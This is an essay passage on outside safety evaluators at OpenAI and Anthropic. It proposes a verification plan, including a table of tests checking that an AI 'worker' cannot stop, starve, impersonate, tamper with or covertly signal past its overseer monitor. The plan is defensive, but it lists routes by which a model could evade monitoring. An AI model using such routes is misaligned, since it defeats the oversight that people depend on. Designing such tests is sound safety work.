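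Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed.

Critics don't think this amounts to employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice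 of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. It quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

On these terms, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the original pledge than anything OpenAI has announced. But the assignments mostly concern how models behave. The closest to a test of an overseer is a second METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, and the two organizations have only preliminarily agreed to it.

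To test isolation, an outsider would need permission to choose the probes, run them without warning and take records directly from the cloud provider. The company could reasonably delay publication of a gap until the gap was closed. It should still let the tester publish how many tests it ran, how many failed and which ones the company refused, since this information would help an attacker very little.

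### A verification plan for the worker and its overseer

How often to repeat a test depends on how much the worker could do between tests. If a permission is set incorrectly just after a daily probe, a worker that takes 10,000 actions a day could take nearly all of them before the next probe. The company should therefore run the relevant probe after every change to permissions, services or connections, and use the regular tests to catch changes that nobody reported. Fault tests interrupt work, so they can be less frequent.

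The company should keep the results in a tamper-evident log, with the date, the identity that ran the test and the version of the settings. This plan would be a reasonable start:

| Separation | Guarantee | Main assumption | Test | Evidence kept | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The worker can't stop, alter or starve the overseer | The hardware and the software that separates virtual machines work correctly | As the worker, try to stop the overseer and change its program; separately, stop the overseer and check that the gate stops the worker | Refusals; seconds and commands until the worker stopped | Probe daily; fault monthly |
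| Credential | No identity the worker can use can gain the overseer's powers | The authority graph includes every identity, and services apply their policies | As the worker, request the overseer's key and role; separately, revoke the overseer's key and check that the alarm sounds | Refusals, policy version, time of the alarm | Probe daily and after every permission change; fault monthly |
| Data | The worker can't change the overseer's evidence, rules, memory or findings | The worker can't alter the provider's log | As the worker, try to write to each store; match the provider's log with the gateway's | Refusals, both logs, every mismatch and its explanation | Daily |
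| Communication | Only the messages in the design pass between the two, and alerts reach a person | The company knows every service that both can reach | Leave a harmless marker as one worker and look for it as another worker and as the overseer; plant an event while the main network is down | Where the marker appeared; time until the alert and until a person acted | Marker weekly and after every new service; planted event monthly |
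| One-way flow | Nothing returns along the observation path | No second connection bypasses the one-way link | Send a marked message from the overseer's side and check that it never arrives; cut the link and check that the overseer notices the missing records | Traffic records on both sides, list of connections, missing record numbers | Monthly and after every repair |
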